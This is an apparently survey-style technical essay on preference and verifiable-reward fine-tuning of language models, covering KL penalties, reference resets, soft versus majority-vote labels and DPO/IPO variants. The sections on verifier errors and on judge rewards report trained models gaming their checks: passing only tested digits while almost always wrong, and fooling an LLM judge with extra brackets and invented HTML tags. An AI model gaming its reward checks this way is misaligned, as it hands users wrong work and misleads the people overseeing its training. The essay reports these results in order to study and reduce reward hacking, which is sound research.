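Other developers keep an anchor. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a β of 0.001 on verifiable tasks, and *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) includes a KL term to limit drift when checkable problems are scarce. The clearest evidence that removing the penalty can do harm comes from *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text. Without the penalty, the model scored higher on a visual math benchmark at most points in training but consistently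 lower on general benchmarks, which the study attributes to forgetting.

### What a correct check tells the model

A check usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Korbak's picture of an inspector who accepts or rejects responses, wrong answers then pass exp(−1/β) times as often as correct ones, which is 37% as often at β = 1 and 0.005% as often at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the inspector rejects every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

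Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result the filtered model. It is the reference model conditioned on being right, and of all the policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. If the reference model is right a fraction A of the time, the filtered model's divergence from it is −log A. At a positive β, the optimal policy is right with probability

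A·exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A·exp(1/β)).

The table shows how much the starting accuracy matters.

| Reference model's accuracy | β that gives 90% accuracy | KL at 90% accuracy | KL at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.8 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.8 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats |

Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it, since the same β produces different accuracies in a strong model and a weak one. The table also shows that a fixed distance budget of 1 nat would be more than enough to reach 90% accuracy on questions the base model gets right half the time, but too small to reach it on the harder ones.

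### Which correct answer?

The optimal policy approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero, but when β equals zero, the filtered model is only one of several optimal policies. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses. The reference model gives the three correct ones 10%, 22% and 18% of the time, so the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. A policy that always gives the first response is also always correct, so without a penalty it earns the same reward. Any positive β favors the filtered model, because it is 0.69 nats from the reference and the repetitive policy is 2.3 nats away.

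In practice a tiny β may not be enough, because a network may be unable to match the filtered model exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies. One keeps the filtered model's proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The other is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third response 88% of the time. Given the two policies' divergences, the objective scores the repetitive one higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

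In a small simulation, a policy had to produce three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, with the first and last the same, but it could see only the previous digit when choosing the next. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222, although the other six correct sequences would have made up about 49% of the filtered model's output. At β = 0.1, 97% of the policy's output was 000. The simulation exaggerates the difficulty, because a large language model can see everything it has written. However, Dymetman also saw collapse at small β when the policy was capable of matching the filtered model, because of the path that gradient ascent took.

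Dymetman offers this to explain a pattern in larger models. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards makes a single answer more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many samples is right can fall, sometimes below the base model's. This doesn't hurt a user who wants one answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can hurt training, because a policy can't reinforce a solution that it no longer produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps an anchor for this reason but replaces the usual penalty with others, such as the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which becomes large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference gives.

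### Moving the anchor

Developers can also keep an ordinary KL penalty and periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. This is a reference reset. After one stage of training at a given β, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, so after k stages the ideal policy is proportional to

π_ref·exp(k·r/β),

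which is also the optimum of a single run at β/k. The table returns to the case of two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, with β = 1.

| Stage | Policy's share of A | KL from that stage's reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The divergence that training penalises shrinks at every stage, while the total distance grows. The three penalised amounts add up to 0.21 nats, less than half the distance the policy has moved.

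Lowering β can give the same ideal result as resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold model in place of human judges. For Pythia 1B, resets reached a higher gold score than any fixed β tested. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

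| Policy | Before RL | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues explain their result by the path the policy took during training. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. They kept training past that point, and the policy settled where small changes to its weights made little difference to the reward. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's responses there. Their theory is that a sharp peak, where nearly identical responses get very different scores, is probably a mistake in the reward model, so a policy in a flatter region is less likely to be exploiting one.

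On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes and lost for the other two (49.2% against 52.8% for the largest). Resets also take many more gradient steps. All of these rewards came from learned reward models, so the results don't show that resets help when a check is already accurate.

### Losing the best answer on the way

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a reason for resets that holds even when the reward is perfect. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples, on average, to produce a best response, but training makes best responses exponentially rare before eventually recovering them. The expected reward rises the whole time. They call this coverage collapse, and it also happens with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of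 any strength towards the base model.

A calculation shows how it can begin. A policy might give the best response, with a reward of 1, 20% of the time, a nearly as good one, with a reward of 0.95, 70% of the time, and a worthless one the remaining 10%. A gradient step strengthens common responses more than rare ones. With a step size of 1, the expected reward rises from 0.865 to 0.876, but the best response falls from 20% to 19.8%, because the second-best response gains more probability than the worthless one loses.

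With a fixed reference, a penalty strong enough to prevent this also keeps the policy from getting close to the best possible reward. To get within ε of that reward, the policy needs a β of roughly ε or less, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best response's probability has fallen nearly to zero. If the reference is reset at each stage, β can stay large, so each stage is a small and relatively easy improvement. If the base model needs C samples on average to produce the best response, and every stage reaches its ideal policy, the shortfall after t stages is at most β·log(C)/t. For C = 6 and β = 1, about 180 stages bring it below 0.01, and the best response becomes more likely at each stage.

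The example behind the theorem has one prompt and needs rewards between 0 and 1. With a single prompt and a pass-or-fail check, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. Across many prompts, however, the average can rise while accuracy on some of them drops. Ackermann and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on competition math without a penalty. In the categories where the model had started below 20% accuracy, its accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy in the easiest categories rose from 87.0% to 87.9%.

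Huang, Jiang and colleagues connect their theory to existing recipes. DeepSeek's training procedures and ProRL reset the reference explicitly, while the Kimi models do so through a loss that compares each policy with the previous one. DAPO and Olmo 3 have no penalty for moving away from a reference. But the theory's full guarantees apply to a simplified model with frozen features and single-turn answers. They also require each stage to come close to its ideal policy, whereas developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per stage. The theory gives good reason to test resets on verifiable tasks, but it does not yet prove that DAPO-style training loses much without them.

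### When the check is wrong

The argument so far assumes that every response that passes the check is correct. But code can pass every available test and still fail on an untested input. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study wrong answers that the checker accepts, which they call hacks, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their checker never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one.

The reward depends only on how often responses pass, so it doesn't favor correct answers over hacks. Different correct answers are tied in the same way, but a tie with hacks has worse consequences. In a simple policy with three possible responses (one correct, one a hack and one rejected), whichever of the first two is more common gains on the other during training. If the policy starts at 30% correct and 40% hacks, training raises both the pass rate and the share of passing responses that are hacks.

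A KL penalty limits the damage only loosely. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference model, whose pass rate is p, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p)/β. The probability of a hack can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. With a starting pass rate of 60% and β = 0.1, the divergence could reach 4 nats, and the bound then allows any change in that probability. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would require a β of 20, but the ideal policy would then raise the pass rate only from 60% to 61%.

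A tight limit on how far the model moves from its base would restrict good changes as much as bad ones. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks, meaning wrong answers the checker accepts, without sacrificing correct answers. If the labels "hack" and "correct" were swapped in any training run, the checker would still accept both kinds of answer, so every reward and update would stay the same. A method that reduces hacks in the original run would therefore reduce correct answers in the swapped one.

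They demonstrated the problem by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. The model began with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its test answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Filtering the training mixture exactly would have left half of the passing answers correct, so most of the harm came from training favouring hacks over correct answers when the checker accepted both. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, the final accuracy was 95.2%. The planted hack was unusually easy, but the audits worked because they supplied information that the checker didn't have.

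Ackermann and colleagues compared a reliable check with an unreliable one on the same task, grade-school math. The reliable check used fixed rules to score the answer and its format. The unreliable one was a small language model that was given the true answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The figures are accuracy on test questions. The last column shows results for gradient regularization, which penalises steep changes in reward and uses no reference model.

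| Reward and policy | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from rules, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When it came from the judge, the larger model scored 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it, having learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These results directly support adjusting the penalty to the reliability of the reward, at least between different kinds of reward. Gradient regularization did best in all four rows, but it doesn't use information about correctness either, and in one of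 Moya and colleagues' simulations hacks increased despite it.

### Certain evidence and repeated evidence

Setting β close to zero for a reliable check is consistent with proportional updating. Hubinger and colleagues interpret β = 0 as treating an observation as certainly true, which is justified when the check is correct. The filtered model still moves further on questions that the reference model answers correctly less often. It moves 0.01 nats when the reference model is right 99% of the time, and 4.6 nats when the reference model is right 1% of the time.

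But the developers mostly cite compute, exploration and stability rather than the strength of the evidence. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* even applies its small penalty to verifiable tasks and omits it from the main runs on tasks that no program can check.

To update proportionally on an imperfect check, a developer following Hubinger and colleagues' proposal would reward each response with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. Suppose 95% of accepted responses are correct and so are 5% of rejected ones, perhaps because the checker misreads unusual formats. Training should then multiply the odds of an accepted response over a rejected one by 19. With rewards of 1 and 0, that takes a β of 0.34, well above the values in any of these recipes. But if the checker never rejects a correct response, the right β is zero however many wrong ones it accepts,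 because every rejected response is certainly wrong. A larger β therefore makes sense as a way to handle wrongly rejected responses, but not hacks. For hacks, the developer has to lower the reward of particular accepted responses, and only an audit or some other source of evidence can show which ones.

Resets are harder to reconcile with proportional updating, because each stage counts the same evidence again. Recounting is harmless when the evidence is certain, since conditioning twice on a correct answer has the same effect as conditioning once. But when annotators split 60–40 between two responses that start out equally likely, one stage at β = 1 gives the preferred response a 60% share, and ten stages give it 98%.

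With a correct pass-or-fail check, the ideal policy never gets further from the original reference than the filtered model, however many resets there are. With a reward model's scores, it can keep moving until it gives only the single highest-scoring response. If the original reference gives that response one time in 10^20, the ideal policy ends up 46 nats away. Even with a correct check, real policies can move further than the filtered model by settling on a few correct answers. A penalty measured from the latest reference won't reveal either problem, so a developer who uses resets needs to keep the original model and measure the distance from that too.

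## Soft labels compared with majority-vote labels

For much of what an assistant writes, such as condolence letters, no program can check which of two responses is better, so the evidence is people's votes. When several annotators compare the same two responses, a developer can record the share who preferred each one (a soft label, such as 0.6) or only the winner (a majority-vote label).

Updating a model in proportion to the feedback requires knowing the share of votes each label received, but whether training on those shares produces better models depends heavily on the loss function.

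### What a majority vote discards

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes a simplified case statistically. In its basic model, m annotators independently label each of n examples, and the probability of each vote follows a logistic curve, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The paper compares a classifier trained on all n × m votes with one trained on the n majority labels.

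Majority-vote labels make a preference look stronger than it is. If 60% of people prefer response A, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators prefers A 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 98% of the time. A reward model trained on majority labels learns these higher figures because it learns to predict the outcome of a vote, not one person's choice. The table shows the effect with five annotators.

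| Share preferring A | Chance that a majority of five prefers A | Reward difference from individual votes | Reward difference from majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 2.94 | 6.76 |

Cheng and colleagues prove that the exaggeration becomes proportional to √m as m grows. The optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so a developer who hires four times as many annotators per pair and keeps only the majority label gets roughly the effect of halving β. Raising β would undo most of the exaggeration, because the factors in the table are fairly similar, between 1.9 and 2.3. But the developer can't recover the original scale from majority labels without knowing the number of annotators and the shape of the curve.

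All this assumes that the reward model learns from many similar pairs and that the majority vote went the other way on some of them. A network that memorises each pair separately treats every winner as certain, so nothing limits the reward difference.

Majority labels also discard information from the votes. If the logistic curve is correct and each example has m annotators, the variance in the estimate of what makes one response better than another shrinks in proportion to 1/m when the classifier uses every vote, but only in proportion to 1/√m when it uses majority labels. Ignoring constants, 16 annotators per example cut the variance to a sixteenth if the classifier uses every vote and to a quarter if it uses majority labels. A majority label is informative only when the vote could have gone either way, and fewer examples have votes that close as the number of annotators grows.

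Training on every vote can do worse than training on majority labels if the assumed curve is wrong. The variance of the classifier trained on every vote then stops shrinking as m grows, while that of the majority-label classifier keeps falling in proportion to 1/√m. Majority labels can therefore be a reasonable choice when nobody knows how annotators make their mistakes. They also do almost as well as the full set of votes when annotators are about equally likely to choose either label for most examples. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, however, the majority-label classifiers had poorly calibrated confidence and made more errors.

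### Losses that stop at a finite distance

Conservative DPO is the simplest way to train a policy on soft labels. It averages the DPO loss over the votes:

−p·log σ(β·g) − (1 − p)·log σ(−β·g),

where p is the share preferring A and g is the log-ratio gap. The weight on the gradient is p − σ(β·g), which reaches zero at

g = (1/β)·log[p/(1 − p)].

If the gap grows beyond this point, the weight becomes negative and training shrinks the gap back to it. This is the proportional rule without the correction for how many people voted.

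In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to the log-odds in this formula. Increasing a preference from 98% to 99% adds as much to the log-odds as increasing one from 50% to 67%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so β loses its effect. Unanimity is common when there are few annotators. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A 51% of the time.

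They suggest that this is one reason a separate reward model can be more robust than DPO. Developers regularise reward models, so the rewards never reach the infinite values needed to fit unanimous labels exactly, and the policy stays closer to the reference model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the share itself as the reward. A response's reward is the probability that people prefer it to a response drawn at random from the same source as the training responses. If that source produces only A and B, equally often, A's reward is 1/4 + p/2 and B's is 3/4 − p/2, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. The difference is p − 1/2, and dividing it by β gives the optimal gap:

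g = (2p − 1)/(2β).

In training, IPO minimises the squared difference between g and a target, which is 1/(2β) for each vote for A and −1/(2β) for each vote for B. Averaging over all the votes gives the formula above. With majority labels, the target for every pair is 1/(2β) in favour of the winning response. IPO still stops at a finite distance, but that distance is the same for a 51–49 vote as for a unanimous one.

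For β = 0.1, the table shows where training with each loss stops and the resulting share of A in the policy's output, assuming the reference model gives A and B equally often.

| Share preferring A | Conservative DPO | IPO with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.05 (98.3%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| 80% | 13.9 (over 99.99%) | 3.0 (95%) |
| 95% | 29.4 (over 99.99%) | 4.5 (98.9%) |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 (99.3%) |

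IPO moves the policy about a quarter as far as conservative DPO when votes are nearly even, and the difference widens as agreement grows. If an experiment uses the same β for both, the two policies therefore differ in how far they moved as well as in the method used.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO using three possible responses and one label per pair, where A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The policy trained with DPO learned to always give A at every β they tried. IPO kept the policy close to the reference when β was large. They had not yet tested IPO on a language model.

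### A loss that slows down without stopping

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use p differently. In the DPO loss, they replace the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average, π(A)^p·π(B)^(1−p), and the probability of the rejected one with the reverse, π(A)^(1−p)·π(B)^p. They do the same for the reference model. When the logarithms are subtracted, what remains is the ordinary gap multiplied by 2p − 1, so the loss of geometric DPO is

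−log σ(β·(2p − 1)·g).

The gradient weight is (2p − 1)·σ(−β·(2p − 1)·g). It is zero for an evenly split pair, so such a pair has no effect on training. For any p above one half, the weight stays positive however large the gap g becomes, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The table gives the weights for a 60% share at β = 1.

| Log-ratio gap | DPO with a majority label | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
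|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.405 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | −0.324 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.393 | 0.054 |

Geometric DPO starts with a fifth of DPO's weight, but its weight shrinks much more slowly as the gap grows. The two weights are equal at a gap of about 2.5, and at a gap of 5 geometric DPO has eight times the weight. If training could change this one gap freely, in small steps at the same learning rate, the gap under geometric DPO would overtake the gap under DPO at about 3.8. Geometric DPO is therefore cautious about a 60–40 vote only if training stops early.

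Furuta and colleagues also used a larger β for geometric DPO than for DPO. On one dataset, geometric DPO worked best at β = 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. The size of an update is proportional to β times the weight, so with these settings geometric DPO's first updates are larger than DPO's when p is above two thirds and smaller when it is below.

Geometric IPO applies the same averaging to IPO. Its target gap is 1/(2β) for every pair that isn't evenly split, and it multiplies each pair's loss by (2p − 1)². Agreement therefore determines how much a pair counts when pairs conflict, but not the gap at which the policy should stop.

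### An early test with simulated votes

Furuta and colleagues compared these losses by training PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. Collecting human votes would have cost too much, so they simulated them with a larger model, PaLM 2-L. They asked it which of two responses was better, "(1)" or "(2)", and converted the probabilities it assigned to those answers into a soft label. They then repeated this with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the two results, because language models tend to favour a particular position.

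In three standard datasets, most of the original pairs received labels between 0.95 and 1, so soft labels could add little. The datasets covered summaries of Reddit posts, conversations focused on helpfulness, and conversations focused on harmlessness. Furuta and colleagues made harder comparisons by pairing each dataset's preferred responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also added Plasma Plan, a dataset of plans for everyday activities such as going to see a movie, and two versions of it with more low-confidence labels.

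PaLM 2-L also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to GPT-4's. "Soft IPO" is IPO with a target of (2p − 1)/(2β).

| Dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | IPO | Soft IPO | Geometric IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Helpfulness | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 18.2% | 21.9% |
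| Harmlessness | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Plasma Plan | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% | 31.5% | 30.4% | 31.8% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Plasma Plan, stairs | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% | 32.3% | 30.6% | 35.1% |

With the same soft labels, geometric averaging improved on both DPO and IPO on all six datasets, while conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO on all six and soft IPO did worse than plain IPO on four. On this evidence, agreement was useful for deciding how much each pair should count, but not for deciding how far apart to move the two responses.

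Furuta and colleagues attribute conservative DPO's failure to a mismatch between fitting preferences and generating good text. They tested how well three of the trained models predicted PaLM 2-L's preferences on Plasma Plan. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% when one response came from GPT-4 and 66.3% when one came from GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy of the three but wrote much worse plans than the other two.

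They also built a toy problem with 100 possible actions, in which the reward rises steadily across the range. The training data cluster around two points, one with low reward and one with high reward. Conservative DPO recovered the data's preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action still had a low reward. This matters because the language models in the main test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

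The toy result is probably due more to β than to soft labels. Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to give a poor answer as a good one, and the good answer's reward is correctly estimated to be 1 higher. Setting β = 1 multiplies the odds of the good answer by 2.7, so the poor answer remains slightly more common. Setting β = 0.5 multiplies them by 7.4, which makes the good answer about 2.5 times as common as the poor one. Christiano and Kirk made the same objection to the Bayesian target, that a policy that matches the evidence isn't necessarily the one to act on.

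The Plasma Plan results fit this interpretation. In all three versions, models trained with the two losses that have no finite stopping point won at least 65% of comparisons, while those trained with the four that have one won at most 47%. Before preference training, the model had won 24.5%. Good plans may have been far from the reference model, in which case a smaller β might have raised conservative DPO's win rate. On the conversation datasets, the IPO methods, which have a finite stopping point, did at least as well as their DPO counterparts.

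Furuta and colleagues also tracked the reward gap, which is β·g averaged over pairs. It rose fastest under DPO, stayed low under conservative DPO, and was in between under geometric DPO. They take this as evidence that geometric DPO reduces overoptimization. But a smaller reward gap shows that the policy moved less on the labelled pairs, not that moving further would have made its responses worse.

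The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy could win by matching that model's preferences. The labels are also the probabilities PaLM 2-L assigned to its own choices, and a model can assign 60% to an answer on which people would agree completely. Furuta and colleagues left the use of votes from real annotators to future work.

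### Votes from real annotators

More datasets now include several judgements of each pair. Fang, Han and colleagues trained reward models on four of them in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). Human annotators voted in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while the ten "voters" for each pair in PersonalLLM were reward models. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs whose votes split evenly. They trained one Bradley–Terry model on the vote shares and another on the majority labels.

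Accuracy is a poor test of soft labels, because a model that gives the right response a 51% chance scores as well as one that gives it 99%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains sets of reward models to reproduce vote shares, instead uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome or share. Lower scores are better. The table shows accuracy and Brier scores for Fang's models on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

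| Model size and training data | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier, soft labels | Brier, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.262 | 0.310 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
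| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 60.4% | 60.0% | 0.248 | 0.235 |

Accuracy was nearly the same with either kind of label. Soft labels gave a better Brier score in four of the six cases, the same score in one and a worse score in one. None of these Brier scores is impressive. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25 on a test with a single winner per pair, and two of the six soft-label models scored worse than that.

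On RewardBench, another test of reward models, the differences in accuracy were larger but inconsistent. With MultiPref data, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 58.6% when trained on majority labels and 44.7% when trained on soft labels, but the 8-billion-parameter model did better with soft labels, scoring 72.6% compared with 69.0%.

As Cheng's theory predicts, the soft-label models gave smaller reward differences between responses. Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1-billion-parameter policy, while a larger reward model provided the gold score. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, soft and majority labels performed similarly. In PPO training, the gold score fell quickly with the majority-label reward model but stayed higher with the soft-label one.

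This is the most direct evidence that soft labels can reduce overoptimization, but it may have a simpler explanation. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so exaggerating the rewards doesn't change which one it picks. In PPO the size of the rewards also matters, and the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.02 for every reward model. The exaggerated rewards from majority labels therefore had much the same effect as a smaller β. A fair test would raise β for the majority-label model until both policies moved the same distance from the reference, and then compare their gold scores.

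Soft labels alone weren't enough to keep PPO training stable. When Fang and colleagues used the same vote shares to train a reward model that predicted both an average reward and a variance for each response, the policy trained against it also deteriorated quickly. They say this was partly because votes can't determine both quantities. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted vote shares unchanged. When they added coarse labels for whether each response was good, normal or bad, training remained stable.

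### How many votes a pair needs

A developer without vote shares could instead assume the same error rate for every pair, which is conservative DPO with a constant p. If the assumed error rate is 10%, every pair has a target gap of 2.2/β, whether or not its annotators agreed.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested a similar shortcut on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 annotations for each of 3,113 items. Kohli trained models on the full vote shares, on majority labels and on majority labels softened by a constant amount, then measured how well each model's uncertainty tracked human disagreement. The correlation was 0.64 for models trained on vote shares and 0.49 for those trained on majority labels, and softening by a constant never raised it above 0.49. Heavy softening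 brought the model closer to the annotators on the most ambiguous items but more than doubled the error on clear ones. Accuracy hardly differed, at 77.8% with vote shares and 76.9% with majority labels.

Kohli then repeated the training with random samples of 3 to 100 annotators per item. About 10 annotators were enough to get 87–95% of the improvement in matching the vote shares, but identifying which items people disagreed about took 20 to 50. Kohli expects the difference between the two measures to hold elsewhere, but not these numbers.

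These figures don't show that a preference dataset needs 10 votes per pair, because Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so a larger sample of annotators also meant more labels in total. If the total number of labels is fixed, each extra vote on an existing pair means one fewer new pair. In Cheng's model, when the curve is correct, the precision of the classifier trained on every vote depends only on the total number of votes, n × m, so 5,000 pairs with 10 votes each are as informative as 50,000 pairs with one vote each. *Judging with Confidence* trains automatic judges on datasets of exactly these two sizes, labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It trains on vote shares when each pair has ten labels, and when each has only one, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward that is highest, on average, when the judge states the true probability. By Cheng's formulas, ignoring constants, reducing the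 ten votes to a majority label would waste about two thirds of them.

A single vote per example also doesn't exaggerate the majority's preference, because no votes are aggregated. If 60% of people prefer A, a randomly chosen annotator will pick A 60% of the time, and a model can learn that figure from many similar pairs. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something similar when adjusting the confidence of trained classifiers. One randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as the full set of votes on all four of their benchmarks, two with real annotators and two with simulated ones.

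Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by a constant to improve calibration, but majority labels can make the result misleading. In one simulation by Tao and colleagues, some examples had a true 70–30 split. Scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, but the error rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn from the true split. For a classifier tested on photographs with real votes, calibrating on majority labels gave a constant of 2.03, while using the full votes gave 3.18. Dividing rewards by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by that constant. If a reward model behaved like this classifier, calibrating it on majority labels would therefore leave β about a third too low.

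When each example has a few votes, training on them one at a time may work better than averaging them. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on the same photographs using different methods. One used the vote shares as soft labels, and another cycled through the individual votes, using a different one on each pass through the data. With 10 votes per image, cycling had a prediction loss of 0.537, compared with 0.579 for soft labels. With all the votes, about 50 per image, methods that used one vote at a time matched soft labels. Majority labels did worse than either, with a loss of 0.73 compared with 0.51 for soft labels.

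Training on individual votes gives the same average loss as training on the vote share, but it adds noise, mostly on images people disagree about. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that this noise led to solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Nobody in these studies tried cycling through votes on preference pairs, but it would need no new loss, because ordinary DPO trained on individual votes has the same average loss as conservative DPO trained on vote shares. A developer who has kept the raw votes can therefore use existing software.

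## Weighting each comparison by agreement, stated strength or a per-example penalty

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no vote share to train on. A developer can still make some comparisons count more than others, perhaps based on how strongly the annotator preferred a response, how well several annotators agreed, or how reliable an annotator has been on other pairs. Some methods use only the policy's own behavior during training, which adds no new evidence about what people want.

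### Two effects of β

Several of these methods change β from one comparison to the next, but researchers disagree about whether raising or lowering it is cautious. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, lower β to make updates more aggressive. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* in effect lowers β on prompts it treats as noisy, to make the loss less sensitive to them. Lowering β does have both effects, but at different stages of training.

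In DPO, the pull on a pair's log-ratio gap g is β·σ(−β·g). The table compares two values of β.

| Log-ratio gap | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

The larger β pulls five times as hard at the start, but its pull fades much sooner. If training could change this one gap freely, in small steps, the gap at β = 0.1 would overtake the gap at β = 0.5 when both were about 7.6. If annotators split 80–20 and training uses all their votes, the gap settles at 13.9 for β = 0.1 and at 2.8 for β = 0.5. A larger β therefore makes the gap grow faster at first but settle at a smaller value, and which effect a developer sees depends on how long training runs.

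The effect of changing β also depends on the optimizer. Adam and its variants, the usual choice for language models, rescale gradients, so multiplying every gradient by five barely changes the steps. This cancels most of the early effect of raising β for the whole dataset, but raising it for one pair in a batch still increases that pair's influence on the update relative to the others.

Ada-DPO, a 2024 method by Hong and colleagues, separates the two effects. It divides each pair's gap by a scale s and multiplies the pair's loss by the same s, so the pull becomes β·σ(−β·g/s). Every pair starts with a pull of β/2, which weakens more slowly when s is large. In one dialogue experiment cited in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins*, a variant of Ada-DPO beat the starting model 56.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for DPO.

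### Margins from stated strength

Annotators can say whether a response is slightly or much better. When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, it used such grades as margins. The loss for a pair becomes −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected − m), where m is larger for stronger preferences. DPO with an offset (ODPO), which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, does the same to the policy's loss:

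−log σ(β·g − m).

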